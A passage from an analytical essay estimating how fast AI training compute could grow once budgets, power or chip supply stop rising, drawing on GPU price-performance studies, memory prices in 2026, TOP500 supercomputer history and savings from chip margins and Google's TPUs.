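Estimates of growth in price-performance range from about 1.3-fold to 1.49-fold a year. The low figure comes from *Trends in GPU price-performance*, which covers 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021. Speed per dollar doubled every 2.5 years (1.32-fold a year) across all the chips, and every 2.07 years (1.40-fold a year) across the models that machine-learning researchers typically used. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) looked at 33 AI chips in 32-bit arithmetic and found a doubling time of 2.1 years, or 1.39-fold a year, which Nesov rounded to 1.4. The 90% range for that estimate is 1.27 to 1.54, which includes all the other estimates.

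Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that performance per dollar grew 1.41-fold a year in 16-bit arithmetic and 1.31-fold in 32-bit across 102 Nvidia chips released from 2007 to 2025. They did not adjust prices for inflation, which averaged about 2.5% a year in the United States over that period, so the real rates are nearer 1.44 and 1.35.

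The highest estimate, 1.49, comes from Epoch AI's data on the chips that companies bought from 2023 to 2025, with each chip weighted by the money spent on it.

| Estimate | Hardware and period | What counts as speed | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trends in GPU price-performance* | 470 graphics chips, 2006–2021 | FLOP per second | 1.32× |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 33 AI chips, up to 2023 | 32-bit operations | 1.39× |
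| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre chips, 2007–2025 | 16-bit operations | 1.41× (not adjusted for inflation) |
| Pilz and colleagues | Whole leading systems, 2019–2025 | 16-bit operations | 1.32× (implied) |
| Nesov | Two whole systems, 2024 and 2026 | 16-bit operations | 1.42× |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Average chip purchase, 2023–2025 | Operations weighted by number of bits | 1.49× |

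The arrival of one chip generation explains much of the gap between 1.4 and 1.49. In Epoch AI's series, price-performance rose 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. From the first quarter to the last, it grew 2.5-fold in 2.75 years, or 1.40-fold a year. The 1.49 figure is the slope of a trend line through all 12 quarters. When a jump follows a flat stretch, a trend line is steeper than the average growth between the first and last quarters.

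Number formats also affect measured price-performance growth. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each, so one 16-bit operation counts as much as two 8-bit ones. On this measure, Nvidia's GB300 scores about 200 times as high as the 2016 P100, a gap that only its 4-bit speed can explain. The closely related B300 does 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second but only 4,500 trillion 8-bit ones, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues, so its score would be about a third lower in 8-bit arithmetic. For a developer who trains in 8-bit arithmetic, price-performance would then have grown about 1.3-fold a year between the same two quarters. This estimate is rough because it corrects only the GB300's score.

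Speed per dollar can also grow more slowly than chip speed, because whole systems can come to cost more per chip. Pilz and colleagues found that the speed of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year and their hardware cost 1.9-fold, so speed per dollar grew 1.32-fold. Each year the systems had 1.6 times as many chips and each chip was 1.6 times as fast, but the cost per chip rose about 1.2-fold. Their data end in March 2025, before most of the Blackwell chips arrived. Nesov's figure of 1.42 includes the move to Blackwell but compares only two systems.

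Long-run growth of 1.4 times a year therefore fits the evidence better than 1.49, and 1.3 remains possible for whole systems. These figures all describe peak speed, but a training run also needs memory capacity and memory bandwidth (how fast a chip can read its memory). Del Sozzo and colleagues found that capacity per dollar grew just 9% a year and bandwidth 8%. After ten years on a flat budget, a developer could buy about 30 times as much peak speed but only 2.4 times as much memory. Unless training methods came to need much less memory per operation, the chips would spend more of their time waiting for data.

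### When power is the limit

If a developer cannot get more electricity, compute grows only as chips do more operations per joule, the unit of energy. (A watt is one joule per second, so this is the same as speed per watt.) Estimates vary for some of the same reasons as before:

- In 32-bit arithmetic, efficiency doubled every three years, or 1.26-fold a year (Epoch AI, 2023).
- For the leading chips it grew 1.4-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024).
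- Nvidia's fastest chip of each year improved 1.55-fold a year in 16-bit arithmetic, as Del Sozzo and colleagues found. That figure includes the move from 32-bit to 16-bit circuits.
- Whole data centres improved 1.34-fold a year, as measured by Pilz and colleagues, who also count the power for cooling and other equipment.

The last figure is the most useful here, because a power connection has to supply the whole site. It also agrees with OpenAI's disclosures. OpenAI's power supply grew 9.5-fold in two years and its estimated computing speed 17-fold, so speed per watt grew 1.33-fold a year. Better cooling won't add much to this rate, because data centres already lose little power outside the computers. Pilz and colleagues estimate that reducing this loss adds less than 5% a year.

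So far, most growth in computing capacity at the largest data centres has come from new power. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for power capacity in a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is 2.3-fold growth a year. The record for computing capacity grew 3.3-fold a year over about the same period, so power accounts for 70% of the growth by the logarithmic method. If power grew only 1.6-fold a year, as Nesov expects for a leading developer after 2027, compute would grow about 2.1-fold a year, and with no new power it would grow 1.34-fold.

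Even that slower growth costs money, because the developer has to keep replacing chips. Suppose a one-gigawatt site replaces a quarter of its hardware every year. Each new chip is about 3.2 times as efficient as the four-year-old chip it replaces, and the site becomes 1.34 times as fast each year. At the 2025 cost of Colossus, about $23 billion per gigawatt, the replacements cost about $6 billion a year.

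It is unclear whether that bill would stay constant. In Pilz and colleagues' data, cost and power grew at nearly the same rate, so the cost per watt barely changed. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the prices of single Nvidia chips rose 14.8% a year while their power use rose only 4.6%, so the chip cost per watt rose about 10% a year. If that trend continues, a developer with a fixed power supply and a fixed budget will run out of money first.

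Pilz and colleagues projected that the leading system of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors, and they considered power a more serious obstacle than money or chips. A developer can ease a local power shortage by splitting a training run across several sites, and they expect companies to do this more often.

### When chips are the limit

When chip factories are the bottleneck, a developer can raise its budget and still get no more computing power. World supply of computing power still grows 2.2-fold a year at the rates in Dean's forecast for AI 2027, because chip area grows 1.65-fold and speed per unit of area grows 1.35-fold.

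In that forecast, factories make the equivalent of 9 million H100-sized chips in 2025 and 25 million in 2027. Newer chips are also faster, so yearly production rises from 11 million to 60 million H100-equivalents. The forecast has been a little too low so far. Dean expected a world stock of 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and 40 million a year later. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. At the latest growth rate, the total would pass 50 million by the end of 2026.

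Dean expects a shortage of wafers to slow growth in chip output to 1.25-fold a year after 2027. If that happens and speed per area still grows 1.35-fold a year, compute grows 1.7-fold a year. At the lower rates that romeo proposed for a long plateau, compute grows 1.44-fold to 1.56-fold a year.

For now, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory are scarcer than logic wafers. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its most advanced logic production. AI companies could therefore get up to eight times as much logic by outbidding makers of phones and other devices, but getting much more packaging or memory requires new production capacity. Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip components explorer*.

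Memory has since become a serious constraint. TrendForce (2026) expects the supply of server memory and high-bandwidth memory, measured in bits, to grow 27% in 2027. Chip speed has been growing faster than memory capacity. In data from Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit speed grew 1.62-fold a year and memory capacity 1.23-fold, so speed per unit of memory grew 1.32-fold. If that trend continues, 27% more memory would allow about 1.7-fold growth in compute (1.27 × 1.32), well below the recent 2.5-fold growth in chip sales.

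Memory makers can beat that rate for a time by moving production from ordinary servers and consumer devices to AI chips. But TrendForce estimates that server and high-bandwidth memory already make up 51% of the world's supply of DRAM (the standard type of working memory) in 2026, so moving all the remaining production to these two uses would not quite double their supply.

| What is scarce | Assumption | Growth in compute per year |
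|---|---|---|
| Money | Flat budget | 1.3 to 1.5× |
| Power | No new power | about 1.34× |
| Power | Power supply grows 1.6-fold | about 2.1× |
| Chips | Dean's rates through 2027 | 2.2× |
| Chips | Output 1.25-fold, speed per area 1.35-fold | 1.7× |
| Chips | romeo's plateau rates | 1.44 to 1.56× |

A complete stop would be less likely for chips than for budgets, because existing factories keep producing. The table's chip rows therefore assume that output still grows, while the first two rows assume that money or power does not.

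### How long the largest developers can outgrow the industry

The world's chip supply does not yet directly limit the leading developers, because they can take chips that would otherwise go to others. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30%. Google and Meta owned another third, but their AI laboratories probably used only about half of that.

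The five therefore probably had less than half of the working total combined. By Epoch AI's later estimates, their share was 38% if installation takes one quarter and 51% if it takes two.

In an Epoch AI example of how quickly this room could disappear, the top two developers have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year, while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, so it doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. If four or five developers all grow this fast, they run out of room sooner.

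After that, a leading developer's compute can grow only as fast as the industry's. Epoch AI concludes that quadrupling compute every year would then require capital expenditure to more than double annually, even with better chips. If price-performance improves 1.3- to 1.49-fold a year, spending has to rise 2.7- to 3.1-fold. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, which is almost 1% of world output, it would reach $7 to 9 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI therefore thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI made the whole economy grow dramatically faster.

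This means compute growth at the largest developers could slow in two steps. It might first fall from fourfold a year to the industry's 2.5-fold, while total spending is still rising fast. It would fall to 1.3- to 1.5-fold only when spending stops rising. The first step could come around the end of the decade even if investors stay confident.

### Whether hardware would keep improving on a flat budget

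All the rates for a flat budget assume that chips keep getting better at the old pace when their makers' sales stop growing. Two rules of thumb give different answers. Moore's law, in its general form, says that a technology improves by a constant percentage each year. Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, says that costs fall by a constant percentage each time cumulative output doubles:

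cost per unit = constant × (cumulative output)⁻ʷ

On a flat budget, Moore's law predicts no change in the rate of improvement, while Wright's law predicts a sharp slowdown. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was close behind because output in most of these industries grew exponentially, which makes a constant gain per doubling of cumulative output also a constant gain per year. Data from a boom therefore can't show which law holds, and their predictions would differ clearly only after growth in output slowed.

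Cumulative sales of AI chips have been growing about 2.5-fold a year and price-performance about 1.4-fold. If price-performance rises as cumulative output to the power w, then 2.5ʷ = 1.4 and w = 0.37, so each doubling of cumulative output cuts the cost of computing speed by 22%. With flat spending, yearly output would grow only as fast as chips get cheaper, so each doubling would take longer and costs would fall more slowly. Price-performance would improve 1.3-fold in the first year but only about 1.05-fold in the tenth.

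Wright's law probably exaggerates the slowdown when applied this way. AI chips share factories, machines and materials with phones and other devices, so the relevant experience is much broader than AI chip sales and builds up more steadily. The law also doesn't match the timing of past gains well. Price-performance grew 1.3- to 1.4-fold a year before 2021, when AI chip sales were small. In 2023 sales grew about sixfold, which should have almost doubled price-performance according to the formula, but Epoch AI's series hardly changed. The 2023 figures are an imperfect test, because prices can lag behind costs when buyers are desperate.

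Chip progress could also slow, though more moderately, because it requires increasing research effort. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that doubling the density of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Research effort therefore had to grow about 7% a year to keep Moore's law going. If the same holds for price-performance and research effort stays constant, each further 1.4-fold gain takes about 7% longer than the one before.

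| What drives improvement | Gain in speed per dollar after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time alone (Moore's law) | 1.4× | 5.4× | 29× |
| Research, with constant effort | 1.4× | 4.3× | 13× |
| Cumulative AI chip output (Wright's law) | 1.3× | 2.2× | 3× |

Todd's argument that hardware gains could drop to near zero seems too strong if chip makers merely stop increasing their research. After a decade of constant research effort, hardware would still improve about 1.2-fold a year. But if research halved, as capital investment in telecoms did after 2000, annual improvement would immediately fall from 1.4-fold to roughly 1.2-fold.

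The slowdown would also come later if research from the boom years takes time to pay off, as Nesov replied to Todd. If the delay is five years and research effort stays constant after spending levels off, price-performance would keep improving 1.4-fold a year for the first five years. A tenfold gain would then take about 7 years, about the same as with no slowdown, but a 2,000-fold gain would still take about 39 years instead of 23. Forecasts for the early 2030s are therefore much safer than Nesov's for the 2040s.

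It is also unclear how much of the past improvement came from Moore's law. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) notes that transistor density rose only 50% in the roughly three years between the A100 and the H100, and the price per transistor went up. Most of the gain came from using transistors better, especially through circuits specialised for matrix multiplication and for numbers with fewer bits. Chip designers may find more such improvements, but extrapolating from cheaper transistors no longer supports the 1.4 figure.

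### Scarcity and rising prices in 2026

Memory prices rose in 2026. Contract prices for server memory had already risen 64% in the second half of 2025, and TrendForce projected a further rise of about 270%, according to Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026). Together, these increases would raise prices about sixfold. In April, Gartner (2026) had forecast that prices for all kinds of DRAM would rise 125% during the year. By July, TrendForce expected increases to slow to 13 to 18% a quarter, which would still raise prices by 63 to 94% in a year.

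AI demand is causing much of this. The high-bandwidth memory in AI chips takes up production lines that could make ordinary memory, so each AI chip makes the rest of the server more expensive too. In May, TrendForce (2026) expected upward pressure on prices to last through 2027.

Memory is also a large part of what an AI chip costs to make. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component costs rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. If components make up a quarter of a chip's selling price, a doubling in memory prices makes the chip 16% more expensive when the seller passes the cost on. That cancels almost half of a normal year's gain in price-performance. Sellers might also raise prices by more than their costs rise. TrendForce thinks expensive memory gives Nvidia a justification for charging more.

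Complete servers show the same pattern. TrendForce expects AI server revenue to grow from $479 billion in 2026 to almost $920 billion in 2027, while shipments grow only 36%, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). The average AI server would cost about 41% more than in 2026. Part of the increase pays for faster machines, but if the average server became 1.6 times as fast, in line with the chips in the leading systems, price-performance would improve by only 13%.

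The effect varies in strength. Dell's revenue from AI servers doubled in the year to July 2026, mainly because it sold more of them and only partly because prices rose. TrendForce's claim that memory will take 68% of cloud companies' capital expenditure in 2027 is hard to believe. At the growth rates it gave in August, that would be about $940 billion, more than the $903 billion it forecast in May for DRAM sales to all customers worldwide. Flash storage accounts for some of the difference, but cloud companies would still have to buy most of the world's memory.

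Developers that rent their chips had an even worse year. Hourly rental prices had risen 30% by May, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI's and Anthropic's own purchases the most likely cause. A fixed budget then bought 23% less time on the same chips, so compute per dollar fell for anyone who could not move to newer ones.

Epoch AI's 1.49 leaves all this out, because its data end in 2025. Price-performance could easily have grown less than 1.4-fold in 2026. But shortages like these happen when demand grows faster than factories can expand, and demand would stop doing that if spending levelled off. Prices would probably fall back in the first years of a plateau, so compute per dollar could then grow faster than its long-run rate.

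### How long large increases would take

Physical limits are unlikely to stop hardware from improving 2,000-fold. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) model assumes that a dollar of hardware now performs 10¹⁸ operations a year and could at most perform 10²³, or 100,000 times as many. That ceiling comes from estimates of how little energy an operation could need and how cheap energy could become, and other obstacles might arise earlier. The practical constraint is how long the improvement would take. The table assumes a constant rate, so slower progress in chip research would lengthen the times shown, particularly in the last column.

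| Growth per year | When it would apply | Years to grow 10-fold | Years to grow 2,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | Flat budget, low estimate for whole systems | 8.8 | 29.0 |
| 1.4× | Flat budget, long-run trend | 6.8 | 22.6 |
| 1.49× | Flat budget, trend since 2023 | 5.8 | 19.1 |
| 1.56× | Slowly growing chip supply | 5.2 | 17.1 |

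## What the largest supercomputers show about growth after budgets level off

Scientific supercomputers have already been through a slowdown of this kind, with growth in computing speed falling between about 2008 and 2013 and staying low since. Governments pay for most of the largest ones, and their budgets rise much more slowly than those of AI companies. These machines are therefore a partial test of the rates in the previous section.

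The main record is the TOP500, a list of the 500 fastest supercomputers that owners have submitted. It has come out twice a year since 1993 and ranks systems by their measured speed on Linpack, a program that solves a large set of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. Speeds are in petaflops (10¹⁵ FLOP per second) or exaflops (10¹⁸).

### Growth before and after the slowdown

*The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* (Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, 2015) reports that the performance of the first system on the TOP500 list, the last system and the average of all 500 each grew 1.91-fold a year until 2008. Growth then slowed to 1.55-fold a year for the last system, and the average slowed from 2013. *Green HPC* (Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues, 2024) also dates the slowdown in the No. 1 system's growth to the second half of 2013.

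| Period | No. 1 system, growth per year | All 500 systems together, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1993–2008 | 1.83× | 1.91× |
| 2010–2014 | 1.91× | 1.63× |
| 2014–2018 | 1.43× | 1.46× |
| 2018–2022 | 1.66× | 1.36× |
| 2022–2026 | 1.19× | 1.43× (from June 2024) |

The No. 1 supercomputer changes only every few years, so its growth is better measured over longer periods. Its speed grew 1.87-fold a year from November 1993 to November 2013 and 1.38-fold a year from then to November 2026, which means the orders of magnitude gained per year roughly halved.

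A single machine can also account for much of the growth in the total. The combined performance of the 500 systems rose 25%, from 14.99 exaflops in November 2025 (*State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026*) to 18.74 exaflops in June 2026 (TOP500, *Highlights*, 2026). More than half of that increase came from LineShine, a new Chinese machine that took first place with 2.198 exaflops. In the following six months, the total rose only 4.4%, to 19.57 exaflops (翁, *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, 2026).

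Pilz and colleagues give a lower figure for the long-run growth of the No. 1 system, 1.45-fold a year from 1994 to 2023. They derive it from a doubling time of 1.87 years in *Green HPC*, but that doubling time does not fit the lists. The No. 1 system ran at 170 billion FLOP per second in November 1994 and at 1.194 exaflops in 2023, so performance grew about 1.7-fold a year. The leading AI systems still grew much faster, at 2.5-fold a year, but the gap between the two trends is smaller than Pilz and colleagues suggest.

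### The slowdown came from the number of processors

To find the cause, Strohmaier and colleagues looked at new systems without graphics chips or other special processors. They split each system's speed into the number of processors and the speed of each one. Speed per processor grew 1.45-fold a year both before and after 2008. The number of processors per system grew 1.29-fold a year before 2008 and only 1.07-fold after.

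Multiplying the factors gives 1.87-fold growth before the break and 1.55-fold after it, close to the growth on the list. By the logarithmic method, larger systems accounted for 41% of the growth before 2008 and 15% afterwards. Nesov predicts this pattern for AI.

The number of processors is only a proxy for spending, though. If processors became more expensive, budgets grew faster than the number of processors, and speed per dollar grew by less than 1.45-fold a year.

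### Three machines with known costs

Three American government supercomputers that once ranked first show directly how much growth came from higher spending and how much from better performance per dollar. The costs below, in 2025 dollars, and the 16-bit speeds come from Pilz and colleagues.

| System | First place from | Cost | Linpack speed | Peak 16-bit speed (FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
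| Summit | June 2018 | $200 million | 144 petaflops | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| Frontier | June 2022 | $600 million | 1,102 petaflops | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| El Capitan | November 2024 | $600 million | 1,809 petaflops | 4.4 × 10¹⁹ |

1. From Summit to El Capitan, Linpack speed rose 12.6-fold in 6.4 years, or 1.49-fold a year.
2. Cost tripled, which is 1.19-fold a year.
3. Speed per dollar therefore rose 4.2-fold, or 1.25-fold a year. The 16-bit speeds give the same result.

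Rising budgets accounted for 43% of the growth. If the budget had stayed at Summit's $200 million, the machine of late 2024 would have been 4.2 times as fast as Summit instead of 12.6 times. At that slower rate, a tenfold increase would take about ten years, compared with just under six at the actual rate.

Frontier and El Capitan cost the same, so they come closest to showing growth on a flat budget. Between them, Linpack speed rose about 1.2-fold a year and 16-bit speed rose 1.6-fold. But from Summit to Frontier, Linpack speed per dollar improved faster, at 1.26-fold a year compared with 1.09-fold for 16-bit speed per dollar. Because the results are so uneven, the six-year average of 1.25-fold a year is more trustworthy than the rate between either pair of machines, though it is still based on only three machines with rounded prices.

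Mixing the prices of public and private systems would distort such a calculation. Comparing Summit with xAI's Colossus, for example, would make price-performance appear to improve only 8% a year. El Capitan delivers about 2.6 times as much 16-bit speed per dollar as Colossus, a larger gap than its somewhat newer chips would explain. Pilz and colleagues note that public projects often get larger discounts, and their own estimate for Colossus could be wrong by a factor of three.

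### Whether budgets really levelled off

The record is mixed. According to Lobner, the US Department of Energy announced $200 million in 2015 for a machine called Aurora, about what Summit cost. The price of a leading American machine then tripled by 2022 and has not clearly risen since. The department's latest deal with the chip maker AMD pays $1 billion for two machines, Roach (2026) reported in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*. That averages $500 million each, although the two may differ greatly in price. The first of them, Lux, entered the TOP500 list in November 2026 at No. 14.

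Part of the No. 1 system's growth after 2013 therefore came from larger budgets. This makes the 1.38-fold rate an upper estimate of growth under a strictly flat budget, unless the owners of the other record machines paid less over time.

### Electricity as a rival explanation

Money was not the only thing that became scarce. For decades, chip makers had benefited from Dennard scaling, the rule that smaller transistors use proportionally less power. The power a transistor uses while switching is roughly:

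power ≈ capacitance × voltage² × clock rate

If a new generation of chips shrinks every dimension by a factor of 1.4, capacitance and voltage each fall by that factor, and the clock can run 1.4 times as fast. Each transistor then uses half the power and takes up half the area, so a chip of the same size can hold twice as many transistors, each running faster, while using the same power. This stopped working in the mid-2000s because transistors at still lower voltages leaked too much current. With voltage fixed, the same shrink and rise in clock rate would double the power used per square millimetre.

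Designers responded by holding clock rates nearly constant and putting more processor cores on each chip. Strohmaier and colleagues found that speed per core stagnated, but speed per processor kept growing at the old rate. An earlier study, which Benhari and colleagues summarise, attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling.

Growth in the number of processors fell from 1.29-fold to 1.07-fold a year, which could reflect limits on power as much as limits on money. Processors kept getting faster, but they also began to draw more power, so a site that kept adding them at the old pace would have needed a much larger electricity supply.

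Later data do not separate the two. Average power use of the five fastest systems was almost constant from 2014 to 2018 and then doubled by 2022. The No. 1 system grew faster from 2018 to 2022, but the cost of the record American machine also tripled in that period.

The distinction matters little for the residual growth rate. Tianhe-2, the Chinese machine that led the list from 2013, used 17.8 megawatts. LineShine uses 42.2 megawatts, according to list data from Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026). LineShine is 65 times as fast as Tianhe-2 and uses 2.4 times the power, so speed per watt grew about 27-fold, or 1.29-fold a year. On a log scale, gains in speed per watt account for 79% of the growth in speed.

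LineShine probably understates the progress in efficiency. It has no graphics chips, because US export controls keep Chinese buyers from getting the best ones, and it does about as many operations per watt as Frontier did in 2023. But the most efficient machines on the list improved at almost the same rate, 1.31-fold a year from 2013 to 2023. *Green500* (2026) reports faster growth, with efficiency doubling every two years since about 2007, or 1.41-fold a year. At these rates, a government with a fixed power supply would have seen its machines improve roughly 1.3- to 1.4-fold a year, slightly more than with a fixed budget.

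*Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) found that gains in speed and energy efficiency both shrank between 2014 and 2018, and that efficiency no longer follows Koomey's law, an older trend of doubling every 18 months. Hardware progress and spending slowed in overlapping periods, so a forecaster cannot attribute the whole slowdown after 2013 to budgets.

### Older machines and missing ones

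The list also turns over much more slowly than it used to. Until 2012, about 190 of the 500 systems were new in each edition. In November 2026 only 27 were, the fewest ever (TOP500, 2026). Replacing the whole list would take about nine years at the latest pace, compared with 1.3 years at the earlier one.

Owners who keep machines longer buy fewer new ones, which slows the growth of the total even if each new machine costs the same. Slower growth also keeps systems on the list longer, whether or not their owners have changed plans, because a system drops off only when 500 others are faster. Benhari and colleagues report that systems stay on the list for 1.4 years on average and that this has not changed in decades. Their data end before the lowest turnover figures, and they could not yet count the full stay of machines that were still listed. They say supercomputers typically run for five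 to seven years, so most keep running long after they leave the list.

More seriously, the fastest computers are missing from recent lists. Entry is voluntary, and a company has to take its machine off paid work to run Linpack. Chinese owners stopped submitting systems in 2022, presumably to avoid attention and US sanctions, and LineShine is the only large exception so far. The TOP500's organisers think growth has moved to AI data centres, according to Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026).

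The slow growth of the list's total since about 2020 is therefore poor evidence about large computers as a whole. The years from 2008 to 2015 are a better test, because companies were not yet building huge AI clusters outside the list.

### How AI systems differ

Growth in AI computing depends more on spending than growth in supercomputers does, so a budget freeze would slow it more. In the data of Pilz and colleagues, rising hardware cost accounted for 70% of the growth in the speed of leading AI systems, compared with about 40% for supercomputers. By their figures, a freeze would cut the growth of leading AI systems from 2.5-fold to 1.32-fold a year. Measured in orders of magnitude per year, that is a 3.3-fold slowdown, while growth of the No. 1 supercomputer slowed only about twofold.

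Their data also show something the TOP500 cannot: from 2019 to March 2025, the speed of the leading company-owned AI systems grew 2.7-fold a year, while the speed of those owned by governments and universities grew 1.9-fold. Both groups could buy the same generations of chips, and both used 16-bit arithmetic, so most of the gap probably comes from how fast their spending grew. Companies' share of total AI computing speed in the data rose from about 40% to 80%. The gap in growth rates is better evidence that spending drives growth than the slowdown after 2008 is, because the end of Dennard scaling affected both groups equally.

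Public budgets also rose, though, so the 1.9-fold rate does not show growth on a flat budget. Summit was so far ahead of other machines in 2019 that the record among public machines grew only about 1.5-fold a year.

Shorter number formats have also sped up AI computation, a gain that Linpack doesn't measure. El Capitan reaches 16.7 exaflops on a version of the benchmark that allows mixed precision, nine times its 64-bit result. Microsoft's Eagle system is only 27% faster than Japan's Fugaku on Linpack but almost seven times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, because Fugaku has no chips designed for such work. AI developers gained speed per dollar by moving from 32-bit to 16-bit and then 8-bit numbers, while the TOP500 has ranked systems by 64-bit performance since 1993. Growth on the list may therefore understate the growth AI developers could get from a flat budget, but only while they can keep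 moving to shorter formats.

AI systems also earn revenue, so success can pay for the next system without a vote in a legislature.

### What the precedent supports

Estimates of annual growth without larger budgets range from 1.25-fold for speed per dollar to 1.45-fold for speed per processor. The higher figure leaves out any rise in processor prices and comes from years before 2015. The record thus fits the range of 1.3 to 1.5 for AI, but supports the lower half somewhat more. Speed per processor grew at the same rate before and after the 2008 break, so the record gives no reason to expect hardware to improve faster when spending growth stops.

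In 2015, Strohmaier and colleagues expected performance to grow about 100-fold in 11 years, compared with 1,000-fold over the same span in the past. They warned that a slowdown in processor improvement would reduce growth further. In the 11 years since, the No. 1 system has become 65 times as fast and the last system on the list only 17 times as fast. Even extrapolating the slower trend proved too optimistic, which is a reason for caution about applying the 1.4-fold rate more than a decade ahead.

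The slowdown also reached the top of the list later than the bottom. Between 2008 and 2013, when growth at the last-ranked system had already slowed, the performance of the No. 1 system still grew twofold a year. Horst Simon, one of the list's editors, told TOP500 that the list had become more top-heavy and that 2012 was the first year in which evidence of a slowdown seemed convincing. The largest AI developers could likewise keep increasing their compute for some years after typical buyers have stopped.

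The history of supercomputers does not help predict when AI spending will level off. Government science budgets follow political decisions, and supercomputing had no boom in private investment that could end in a crash. The levelling off was also temporary, as the price of the leading American machine tripled within four years once the government decided to pay for exaflop machines.

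## One-time gains that could soften the slowdown

On a flat budget, better hardware makes training runs about 1.4 times as large each year. Developers can also get more training compute for the same money in other ways, such as buying chips sold at a lower profit margin or training for longer. Each of these has a limit, and once developers reach those limits, growth returns to about 1.4 times a year.

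To compare such gains, we can convert each one into the time that hardware progress would need to deliver the same increase. For a gain of k times:

years gained = ln(k) / ln(1.4)

After spending stops rising, a one-time 1.5-fold gain equals 1.2 years of growth, a doubling 2.1 years and a fourfold gain 4.1 years. During the boom, when Nesov's training systems get 3.55 times as fast each year, a doubling equals only about half a year of growth.

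### Chip margins and in-house chips

Nvidia sells its products for about four times what they cost to make. It reported a gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) of 74.8% for the quarter to 25 October 2026. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the margin on the B200 chip at about 80%. If demand stopped growing, competition could force prices down.

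A developer would save less than these margins suggest, because chips are only part of the cost. In the discussion under *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov calculates an upper bound using an H100 system that costs about $49,000 per chip, including $33,800 for the server. If 90% of the server price were avoidable margin, removing it would save 62% of the total. Nesov rounds this to "maybe 60% at most", which would let the same money buy 2.5 times as much compute and is worth 2.7 years.

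Other estimates in the discussion are mostly lower. One commenter expected most of Nvidia's margin to disappear by 2030, making data centres 30 to 60% cheaper, a gain of 1.1 to 2.7 years. Another, romeo, expected a fourfold gain as the margin gradually fell. Nesov objected that Nvidia's products make up only $22 billion of the roughly $50 billion cost of a one-gigawatt data centre, and put Nvidia's margin at about 25% of the total. Removing that margin would gain 0.9 years.

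Nvidia's accounts support this lower figure. Its operating income, which also subtracts research and other running costs, was 67% of revenue. If Nvidia gave up that share of the $22 billion, the data centre would cost $14.7 billion, or 29%, less, which is a gain of one year.

Buyers have not yet received much of this gain through lower margins, since Nvidia's gross margin was 73.4% a year earlier. The company expects a gross margin of 71 to 72% next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Expensive memory could explain that fall as easily as lower prices, so a shrinking margin does not prove that compute is getting cheaper.

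Some developers already avoid much of Nvidia's margin by using other chips. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) estimates that Google's Ironwood chip costs Google 44% less to own and run than an Nvidia GB200. Ironwood's peak speed is about 10% lower, so Google gets 1.6 times as much speed per dollar, which is worth 1.4 years. Customers who rent the chips from Google save up to 30%, which is worth 0.7 years after adjusting for the lower speed.

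The gap is larger for hardware alone. Anthropic agreed to buy 400,000 Ironwood chips in finished racks for about $10 billion, or $25,000 each, while Nesov's figure for a Blackwell chip with its share of a rack is $55,000. For the same computing speed, the Ironwood chips cost half as much. This comparison is rough because the two prices may not cover the same equipment.

These savings are another form of the margin gain, so a developer cannot get both in full. Google also pays a margin to its supplier Broadcom, but a much smaller one than Nvidia's. Google trained Gemini 3 entirely on its own chips, called TPUs, and Anthropic relies heavily on TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, which Amazon designs to give the most performance per dollar of total cost, according to SemiAnalysis. OpenAI had not installed any TPUs when Patel and colleagues wrote, but it had already saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips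 because it might do so. Nvidia gave the discount by investing in its customers instead of cutting prices, so the discount does not reduce Nvidia's reported gross margin.

The first outside tests of Ironwood suggest that its advantage depends on the task. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) found that Ironwood produced up to 50% more output per dollar than Nvidia's B200 when both chips ran a trained model in 8-bit arithmetic. Nvidia did better in 4-bit arithmetic, for which Ironwood has no circuits. The tests did not cover training.

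### Shorter number formats

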